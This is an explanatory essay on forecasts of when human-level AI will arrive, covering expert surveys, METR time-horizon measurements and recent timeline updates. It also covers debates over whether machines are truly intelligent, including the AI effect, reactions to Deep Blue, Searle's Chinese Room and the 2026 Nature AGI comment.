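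In 34 of the 95 predictions, AI was 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala called this weak evidence that forecasters prefer that distance. Forecasters may prefer it because such a date makes their work seem important, yet nobody can prove the forecast wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the rival theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, but rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

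Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The two had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. That entry applied to 62 predictions, exactly the number they had attributed to experts. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks counted as experts in some rows and as non-experts in others. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

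Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field:

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People trying to build general intelligence expected it soonest, and people outside the field were the most doubtful. Forecasters still favored dates about twenty years away, but only about a quarter of ordinary AI researchers' predictions fell there, and Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse.

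Armstrong and Sotala also compared current predictions with 15 that had already failed. The two sets looked alike, and they suspected that both contained the same errors. Part of that similarity is unavoidable, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if it named an earlier year. A 1970 prediction that AI would take fifty years, for example, could not be among the failures.

A larger difficulty is that the collection consists of predictions that people chose to publish. Armstrong's rule for polls counted Michie's 67 computer scientists as a single prediction, although they far outnumbered the individuals with known public forecasts from before 1980. Most of those individuals were too optimistic, unlike most of Michie's respondents. The early optimism was typical of people who made public forecasts, but perhaps not of the field.

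### What researchers answered when asked

Michie had asked how long it would be before computers showed intelligence at the level of an adult human. The possible answers were 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years, with no option for "never". Respondents who thought the goal impossible could only choose "more than 50", so the poll cannot separate them from those who thought it would just take that long.

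The next influential survey came forty years later. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040, and only about 4% of the 170 respondents said the chance would never reach 50%. Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that the sample leaned toward believers. Seventy-two respondents had attended a conference on AGI, a small specialty within AI, and only 29 were among the field's 100 most cited authors. In Walsh's own survey, specialists in AI and robotics typically gave dates decades later than people outside the field did.

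Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, also distrusted the Müller and Bostrom sample. In 2016 he wrote to 193 senior researchers who had been honored as Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and 80 replied. He asked when we would achieve superintelligence, quoting Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

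In MIT Technology Review, Etzioni added the last two groups together and reported that for 92.5% of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". This grouped people who expected superintelligence in 2045 with people who thought it impossible. Three quarters of these senior researchers expected it to arrive eventually. In a reply in the same magazine, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell objected to treating "more than 25 years" as beyond the horizon, and to a headline about whether experts saw a threat when Etzioni had asked only about timing. Even a respondent who accepted the 2040 date for human-level machines and expected superintelligence a few years later would have ticked "more than 25 years".

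Grace and colleagues began their surveys in the same year. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they wrote to all 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 answered. In this and later rounds, they asked separately about machines that outdo people at every task and at every occupation, and called the second "full automation of labor". In 2022 they surveyed authors at the same two conferences and received 738 answers. About 15% of those invited took part in the larger 2023 round.

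For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when machines would be able to do certain shares of the tasks that humans are paid to do, rather than all of them. The median answers were 25 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%. Attendees of the conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates than the others, which fits Walsh's complaint about samples.

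In 2025 an AAAI presidential panel on the future of AI research asked how likely it was that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that 76% of the 475 respondents called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question gave no date, and someone who answered "very unlikely" could have expected another method to succeed within five years. The answers are also hard to score, because developers keep changing their methods and nobody specified how large a change would make an approach no longer "current". Voss nevertheless presents the figure alongside a forecast of when AGI will arrive, as though the two supported each other.

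The Forecasting Research Institute ran the newest large survey of experts on AGI dates from April 20 to May 11, 2026, through its standing Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which that would happen if it did. The survey defined AGI as beating a top-10% expert on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether AGI forecasts can be graded. The median year was 2050.

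The institute made the panel the judge, which ensured that someone could settle the question. But the forecast then depends on whether the panelists are willing to call a machine intelligent, as well as on what machines can do. If the AI effect is strong among experts, the panel will not agree that a machine is intelligent until well after one exists.

In an earlier LEAP question, the panel divided its forecasts for 2030 among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, so panelists who expected less had no suitable choice. Michie's list of answers also lacked a choice for the most skeptical respondents.

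| Survey | What machines can do | Even odds by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | Adult human-level intelligence | 2022 or later | 50 or more |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions | 2040 | About 27 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task | 2061 | 45 |
| | Every occupation | About 2138 | 122 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 90% of paid tasks | 2043 | 25 |
| | 99% of paid tasks | 2068 | 50 |
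| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | Every task | 2060 | 38 |
| | Every occupation | 2164 | 142 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task | 2047 | 24 |
| | Every occupation | 2116 | 93 |
| LEAP, 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks, by the panel's agreement | 2050 | 24 |

The dates in the table depend on the milestone at least as much as on the year of the survey. The last two surveys both put their nearer milestone 24 years ahead, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala had found, even though AI progressed very fast between 2023 and 2026. The two surveys had different respondents and definitions, so this does not show that researchers simply moved the date back as time passed.

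### One survey, two dates

The 2023 round shows how much a question's wording can matter. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents about tasks and 774 about occupations, and told both groups to "think feasibility, not adoption", that is, to ignore whether anyone would use the machines. Since occupations consist of tasks, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

The answers instead put occupations later than tasks. The 10% dates were 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, and the 50% dates were 2047 and 2116, a gap of 69 years. That gap was about 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022, so it has persisted through changes of sample and seven years of progress. A newspaper could truthfully cite the same survey to report that AI researchers expect machines to outdo people within 24 years, or that they expect it to take most of a century.

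Several differences between the questions may have contributed. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some people may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or considered adoption despite being told not to.

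The way respondents are asked to state their uncertainty has a subtler effect. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how likely machines were to reach the milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. They asked the other half how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Someone with settled beliefs would give the same forecast either way. For example, if you think the chance reaches 50% after 17 years, you should put it a little above 50% at 20 years.

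The respondents' combined forecasts depended on how the question was asked. When asked in how many years machines would reach a given probability of being able to do every task, they put even odds 17 years after 2023, in 2040. When asked how probable this was within a given number of years, they put even odds 34 years out, in 2057. The second question also produced later dates in the earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, and their published date of 2047 lies between them.

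To combine the answers, they fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that always climbs toward 100%, to each person's three points. They then averaged the curves and read off the year in which the average crossed 50%. The method therefore treats every respondent as expecting the milestone eventually. People who think it impossible show up only as very late dates, so the method cannot measure how common "never" is.

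Even with effects of this size, the surveys are useful evidence of changes in opinion, though weaker evidence of the date itself. The forecast fell from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and differences in wording cannot explain the drop because both rounds asked the same question and combined the answers in the same way.

### What "long" means in 2026

In October 2026, Voss reported that a former OpenAI researcher had pushed AGI "back to 2034", and the headline treated a date eight years away as a setback. Michie's respondents would have found that date very optimistic. The researcher was Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Voss described 2027 as Kokotajlo's original median. In a later note, Kokotajlo and his colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most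 likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median differ because forecasts of this kind have a long tail, so a forecaster can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still put most of the probability after it.

The 2034 forecast was also nine months old. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had shortened their estimates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development much. A company would then choose AI researchers alone over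 a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given only even odds of reaching that point before 2029.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed their minds. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. METR described much of that evidence as open to several interpretations. Other forecasters' views shifted in the same direction that month. Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

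Some of the short forecasts are as vague as Ng's Mars comparison. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". As Lee notes, the report grades its past predictions, and it counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But it does not define AGI, so nobody can say what would make this prediction wrong.

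Recent forecasts of slow AI progress have mostly underestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had predicted the slowest progress. AI experts came closer but were still too slow. Mostly only the heads of AI companies had been too fast, and only slightly. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow, although he had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030.

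Forecasts with very short timelines have run ahead of events too. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo put it at about 75%.

### METR's time horizons

Several of these forecasts rely on METR's time horizons, which have become the most common measure of AI progress. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the human completion time rises. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs, since AI usually finishes a task several times faster than a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion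 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do all jobs. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, they have clear criteria for success, and the people timed on them start without background knowledge, as a new employee would.

The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that it would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, as described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of about 5 to 66 hours because the test contained few long tasks. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about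 every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in the autumn of 2028.

Nobody knows what a given time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, would mean for jobs or research. In April Kokotajlo assumed that an automated coder would need to complete year-long tasks 80% of the time; he had earlier assumed three-year tasks. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted that any finite horizon corresponded to an automated coder and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up human programmers.

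The models did worse on the November tests that called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress has been fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because developers can train a model on thousands of attempts that a program marks right or wrong.

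The next day, a skeptical reply, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), compared benchmark estimates with data that OpenAI and Google had released on how their staff use AI. Naam estimated from other test scores that the best models of September 1 would complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. The company data put the horizon for real work at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark estimate was 133 and 177 times as long. Naam notes some objections, including that the test scores may be a poor guide, that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the tasks staff gave to AI may have been impossible.

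The effect of this gap on timelines depends on how fast real-work horizons grow. A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, so if real-work horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would lag the benchmark by a little over two years. Naam argues that they grow much more slowly and that the gap widened between June and October. If that continues, the delay could be many years. Errors in the benchmark matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The case for a long timeline now depends largely on how quickly skill on checkable tasks carries over to messy ones, and a few more quarters of company data would be good evidence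 about that.

### What a long-timeline claim has to specify

"Decades away" can mean almost anything unless the speaker supplies some details:

- What machines will be able to do, at what cost, and whether physical work counts. Moving from 90% to 99% of tasks added 25 years for the respondents of Gruetzemacher and colleagues.
- A date and a probability. "Not before 2040" could mean a 5% chance by then or a 45% chance.
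- Whether the date is for when machines could do the work or for when employers will use them to do it.
- Any conditions, such as no war and no deliberate slowdown. Without them, a forecaster can blame a miss on events that the forecast never mentioned.
- Who decides whether it has happened, and by what test.
- What should happen in the next year or two if the claim is right. Otherwise nobody can learn anything from a fifty-year forecast for most of fifty years.

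A checkable version might be: "If no law slows development, there is less than a 10% chance that by the end of 2036 machines will be able to do 90% of desk work as well as a top expert, at no more than five times the expert's cost, as judged by a named panel. By the end of 2027, AI will still fail most of the week-long tasks that companies give their own staff." A skeptic who says this could be proved wrong within thirteen months, whereas Ng's comparison with Mars sets no date by which it could be checked.

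## What do people mean by "not real intelligence"?

Even if machines come to do everything forecasters describe, some critics will deny that they are intelligent. These critics may mean that a machine can do only one thing, that it reaches its answers in the wrong way, or that it doesn't understand or feel anything. People in AI have said since about 1970 that critics who switch from one of these complaints to another each time a machine succeeds can seem impossible to satisfy.

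### The AI effect

The computer scientist Larry Tesler gave the AI effect its best-known wording. People usually quote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, but his *CV* says his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquotation is an unobjectionable description of a field that always works on unsolved problems, which is roughly how Haigh describes AI. Tesler was talking about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence. They conclude, he wrote, that anything a machine or an animal can do must not be intelligence.

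Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed the field's founders for her history *Machines Who Think* (1979), wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics said it wasn't thinking. She found it paradoxical that other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the problems they haven't solved. In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks told Wired that once researchers work out a piece of intelligence, it stops seeming magical and people call it mere computation.

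Claude Shannon had foreseen the choice before any program played chess. In a 1949 lecture, which he published as *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he recommended chess to researchers partly because people thought playing it well required thinking. He said a successful program would force us either to admit that machines might think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'", and he did not suggest that the second response would be unfair.

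Checkers came first. In a 1959 paper, Arthur Samuel of IBM described a program that taught itself the game. The program was never very strong, as Brainwagon's *Claude Shannon on Chess* (2007) notes, but in 1962 it won a widely publicized game against the American player Robert Nealey. In 1994 a Canadian program, Chinook, won the world title, and by then few people still treated checkers as a test of intelligence. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (van Gelder, 1997) observed that arcade games, bridge programs and pocket chess machines beat people thousands of times a day and that nobody noticed any more.

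Speech recognition also stopped being called AI, though more quietly. In 1997 Dragon Systems began selling a program that took dictation at normal speaking speed. Most such programs used hidden Markov models, statistical models that infer the most likely words from a series of sounds. Billions of people now use this technology on their phones and call it dictation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom said in 2006 that a technology loses the label "AI" once it is useful and common enough.

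A change of label alone is weak evidence that anyone has redefined intelligence. A company that sells dictation software has little reason to call it AI, and during an AI winter it had good reason not to. The AI effect is clearer when people had named a task as a test of intelligence beforehand, and chess is the best-documented case.

### What people said about Deep Blue

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue first played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. It won the opening game, and an essayist in Time called Kasparov's loss "species-defining". Kasparov went on to win the match 4 to 2. According to Science Musings (1996), most commentators were relieved that human brains were still superior, so they must have thought a different result could have shown otherwise.

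Kasparov was one of those who saw intelligence in Deep Blue. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he described the computer pushing a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. He thought this an extremely human move, because he saw no forced way for the computer to win the pawn back and a person would have made the move on instinct. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated six moves ahead, to the point where it recovered the pawn. He asked whether the move was intelligent if the computer had made it for completely different reasons from his.

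The New York Times put a similar question to several experts that month, in an article The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. Herbert Simon said he would describe Deep Blue as thinking. In his view, thought combines recognition with selective search, and Deep Blue discarded useless moves as well as examining huge numbers of them. The philosopher John Searle disagreed. He said chess is mathematically trivial because both players can see everything and every position has a best move, so a better chess machine matters no more than a better pocket calculator. He added that human intelligence requires consciousness, asking, "Does the computer worry about its next move?"

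IBM's own team also played down Deep Blue's intelligence. In May 1997 a message on the Humanist mailing list, *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, quoted a passage in which IBM's Murray Campbell said there was "no psychology at work" in the machine. The passage called the computer less intelligent than the stupidest person. People were therefore already giving the main reasons for denying that Deep Blue was intelligent before it had won a match.

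Deep Blue won the rematch that month by 3.5 to 2.5. Chabris, in *Brave New Chess World*, writes that its play in the second game shocked even its developers. The reactions afterward varied a great deal in quality:

- George Johnson, in *Man Still Most Interesting Computer*, reported that people who felt diminished could easily explain the defeat away, since nobody would be surprised if Kasparov lost a race against a train.
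- A columnist in the Denver weekly Westword called Deep Blue a "glorified washer-dryer" that did exactly what its handlers told it to do, which was Lovelace's point with an insult added.
- John McCarthy, in a review for Science, *AI as Sport* (1997), complained that researchers had turned chess into a sport. It was as though geneticists had spent decades breeding fruit flies to race, he wrote, and had ended up with "very fast fruit flies".
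- An essay on the Washington Examiner's site accepted that computers only calculate and was alarmed for that very reason, because this one had played like a human.

Drew McDermott gave the most careful response in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997). A year earlier, he had told his students that computers were many years from challenging the best players. He agreed that Deep Blue was not intelligent but rejected the usual reason. He argued that it was unintelligent because it was so narrow that it could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, had made the same observation after the first match, noting that a program that chose moves of extraordinary quality could not answer "What is checkmate?"

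People who denied that Deep Blue was intelligent usually said that it searched "blindly" through 200 million positions a second without understanding any of them. McDermott replied that every real explanation of intelligence will break it down into steps that are not intelligent, since no single neuron is intelligent either. When people told him that grandmasters do not search like that, he asked how they knew. He suggested that a grandmaster's skill might consist largely of comparing the position on the board with 10,000 that he has studied. We would call the grandmaster insightful because the right one "just occurs to" him, but we would call a computer that made the same comparisons blind because we could see every laborious step. McDermott called Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent.

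Denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess, he added, is like denying that an airplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. A subscriber to Humanist made the same comparison, but Hofstadter, who had changed his mind about whether chess requires thought, used it to argue that a machine can bypass thinking altogether. Since both sides use the analogy, it can't settle the disagreement. "Fly" describes a result, but people disagree about whether "think" describes a result or a way of reaching it. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, points out that the meanings of such words can broaden. In 1936 Turing used "computer" only for people who calculate, but by 1950 he had to distinguish human computers from digital ones.

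### The Chinese Room

Searle's complaint about consciousness came from an argument in his 1980 paper, *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. It is the strongest argument behind the phrase "not real intelligence", because it applies even to a machine that performs perfectly. Searle was responding to Roger Schank's programs at Yale, which answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, receives it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program would answer no, although the story does not say.

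Searle distinguished two claims about AI programs. Weak AI is the claim that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance by making hypotheses precise enough to test. Strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states, and that its program explains how people understand. Searle objected only to strong AI. Many people now use "strong AI" to mean human-level AI, but that is a claim about ability, and Searle's argument doesn't apply to it.

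The argument asks you to imagine doing the computer's job yourself:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, and rules in English for matching the two by the shapes of the symbols.
2. A third batch arrives, with more rules for choosing which symbols to pass back. The people outside call the batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", and they call his symbols "answers", but he does not know this.
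3. He becomes so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.
4. He still does not understand a word of Chinese. He does not even know that the story is about a hamburger.
5. He has done everything that a computer does when it runs the program. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding, whoever or whatever runs it.

Others had imagined similar scenarios before Searle. Leibniz described walking around inside an enlarged thinking machine and finding only parts that push one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a 1961 Soviet story in which 1,400 mathematics students pass numbers around a stadium for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a Portuguese sentence. But Searle's version drew far more replies. The journal printed 27 commentaries with it,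 and by 1991 the computer scientist Pat Hayes had defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle.

Searle had already met most of the main replies while giving talks, and he answered them in the paper. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules, the paper and the store of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Searle also argued that if a subsystem of the man understands, then his stomach might understand things too, since we can also describe digestion as processing information.

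That answer works against anyone who thinks that all information processing is understanding, but it is weaker against the philosopher David Cole. He asked what would happen if the people outside asked questions such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers would not be Searle's or express his memories or opinions. If anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is someone else, whose beliefs come from the program. Searle can reliably report that *he* does not understand Chinese, but his report is not evidence about whether another mind in his head does.

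In the robot reply, the computer is inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that it can connect the symbol for a hamburger with actual hamburgers. Searle noted that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but to him they are all still meaningless shapes. Here too, he assumes that if he does not understand the symbols, neither does the robot.

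The brain-simulator reply is the hardest for Searle to answer. If a program copied the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, it is hard to see how the speaker could understand Chinese and the program could not. Searle imagined a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He argued that a simulation copies the pattern of the firings but lacks the brain's power to cause understanding. He did not identify that power or say how anyone could detect it, so his answer relies on our finding it absurd that water pipes could understand, though a brain doesn't obviously seem capable of understanding either if you look only at its parts.

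Imagination is also a poor guide at the scale of current systems. A language model with 400 billion adjustable numbers does at least one multiplication with each of them to produce a single token. A man in a room doing one multiplication a second would need more than 12,000 years per token. Our sense that nothing in the room understands comes from picturing a person with a rulebook, which bears very little resemblance to such a system.

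Searle thought that machines could think. "We are precisely such machines," he wrote, and he allowed that people might one day build an artificial one out of neurons or some other material with the same powers. He rejected the idea that a program by itself is enough for thinking. No achievement by a language model can refute him, because the man in his Chinese Room already gives perfect answers. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* nevertheless holds that language models fatally undermine the argument. A refutation would have to come from what happens inside the models or from a flaw in the argument, such as the one Cole found.

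### From thinking to feeling

While Searle was writing, the MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle was studying how ordinary people dealt with the same question. Her *Computer as Rorschach* (1980) drew on interviews with people who used computers at work and at home. An airline ticket agent first described the computer as neutral and passive, but later in the same conversation talked about it almost as a person. When Turkle raised the prospect of computers as judges or psychotherapists, many people were surprised by how strongly they reacted. Some said intelligent computers could exist only in science fiction, then added that they "ought not be allowed to happen". Turkle concluded that people have a stake in keeping a clear line between the human and the artificial.

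In *The Second Self* (1984), her book based on this fieldwork, Turkle described how people changed their view of what separates them from machines. Children who grew up with computers compared themselves with machines, whereas earlier children had compared themselves with animals. Reason distinguishes people from animals, but it no longer seemed to distinguish them from machines, so the children settled on feelings. Many adults did the same. They accepted that simulated thinking might be thinking, but not that simulated feeling was feeling.

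Turkle's fieldwork shows how people moved the line from thinking to feeling, but not how many did, because she did not count them. The new position also had a precedent, since Jefferson had demanded felt emotion in 1949. Critics who adopt it replace a claim that machines' performance was disproving with one that performance cannot disprove. Anyone can check whether a computer has won a chess game, but there is no agreed way to check whether it minds losing.

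### Is it irrational to move the test?

Suppose a critic is 90% sure that only a general reasoner could beat the world chess champion. The critic thinks a program about to play the champion has a 1% chance of being a general reasoner, in which case it will certainly win. If chess does not require general reasoning, a narrow program has an even chance of winning. The program then wins.

If the critic knows only the score, there are two main explanations for the win. One is that the critic was right about chess and the program is a general reasoner, which had a prior probability of 90% × 1%, or 0.9%. The other is that the critic was wrong about chess and the program won, which had a prior probability of about 10% × 50%, or 5%. The critic should lower the probability of being right about chess from 90% to about 15%, and raise the probability that the program is a general reasoner from 1% to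 about 17%.

The critic then examines the program and finds that it wins by searching 200 million positions a second and fails at everything else. This rules out general reasoning, and with it the remaining 15%, which depended on the winner being a general reasoner. The critic must now admit to having been wrong about chess but need not credit the program with reasoning, because the only reason to do so was that mistaken belief. Chess had seemed a good test because people who play it well can also hold a conversation and plan a journey, but a machine can have one of these skills without the others.

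A second critic hears the score and says at once that chess never required intelligence and that the real test is the board game go. This critic has not asked how the program won, and would have said the same if the program had been a general reasoner. Both critics deny that the program is intelligent, but only the first has learned anything from the match.

In practice, a few questions help to tell them apart:

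- Did the critic name the new test before a machine passed it? In 1996 the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested go, or filling in a tax form without getting an audit. A program beat one of the world's best go players, Lee Sedol, in 2016.
- Can the critic explain what was wrong with the old test by pointing to how the machine passed it? McDermott could, and the Westword columnist did not try.
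- Would ordinary people pass the new test? If not, it measures something other than the intelligence that we credit people with.
- Has the critic become less confident? Someone who is 90% sure of each of ten barriers should expect to be wrong about one. If machines pass five of them, the chance that the confidence was justified and the critic merely unlucky is remote: a run that bad would happen about once in 600 times, if the barriers are independent.

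Searle does well on the first question, since he stated his standard 17 years before Deep Blue won and never changed it. The third is harder for him, because we cannot observe other people's understanding either. He replied that the issue was what we mean when we say other people understand, not how we know that they do. But applying his standard requires knowing who meets it. He accepted that it would be rational to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, until we learned that a program was running it.

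### Has human-level intelligence arrived?

In a *Nature* comment published in February 2026, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks largely try to hold machines and people to the same standard. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They do not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman ability, which people lack or need not have. According to Erika Johnson, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest covers ordinary conversation and basic literacy, the second covers olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, and the highest covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. In February they placed language models in the lower two tiers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November is a strong reason to add the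 third.

They also answer a list of objections, among them that language models are "stochastic parrots", that they understand only words and that they have no sense of self. Philosophers discussed these answers in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a news site for their profession, and many were unimpressed:

| Objection to language models | Answer by Chen and colleagues | Reply on Daily Nous |
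|---|---|---|
| They have no model of the world | They need only be able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different | Ali Hasan: this conflicts with the Chinese Room, which the answer ignores |
| They have no body | We would call an alien who spoke to us by radio intelligent, and Stephen Hawking's disability did not reduce his intelligence | Will Conner: a body matters because it supplies feedback, and Hawking had one |
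| They have no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi also answered only when someone asked | Conner: general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations |
| They make things up | People have false memories and assert them confidently | Elisa Freschi: the models' mistakes are unlike human ones |
| They need far more data than a child does | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year | Freschi: so large a difference suggests that children learn in another way |

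Daniel Story pointed out that if general intelligence is defined as doing almost everything a human mind can do, and controlling a body is one of those things, Chen and colleagues cannot dismiss the demand for a body as bias toward humans. The linguist Emily Bender's *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026) argues that likening language models to disabled people degrades those people, because it compares them with something that is plainly not human. That is a reason not to use the example, but the example of the radio-speaking alien supports the same point without it.

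Chen and colleagues note that current models make things up less often, but another commenter on Daily Nous raised a stronger form of the objection. The commenter wrote that a philosophy professor can say roughly which of their own answers are likely to be wrong, whereas nobody can predict a language model's errors. Researchers can test that claim by comparing a model's stated confidence in its answers with how often they are right.

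In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the test themselves. They argue that success on benchmarks is not enough to satisfy Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which also requires a system to be reliable, cope with new situations, pursue its own goals and reason over long periods. They cite an experiment on judging news sources in which models often gave the same verdicts as people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers.

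This is a good way to argue that AI isn't real intelligence, because the standards are older than the machines and people can check them. As of December 2026, the results are mixed. The 27-hour tasks in METR's November tests weaken the objection about long periods.

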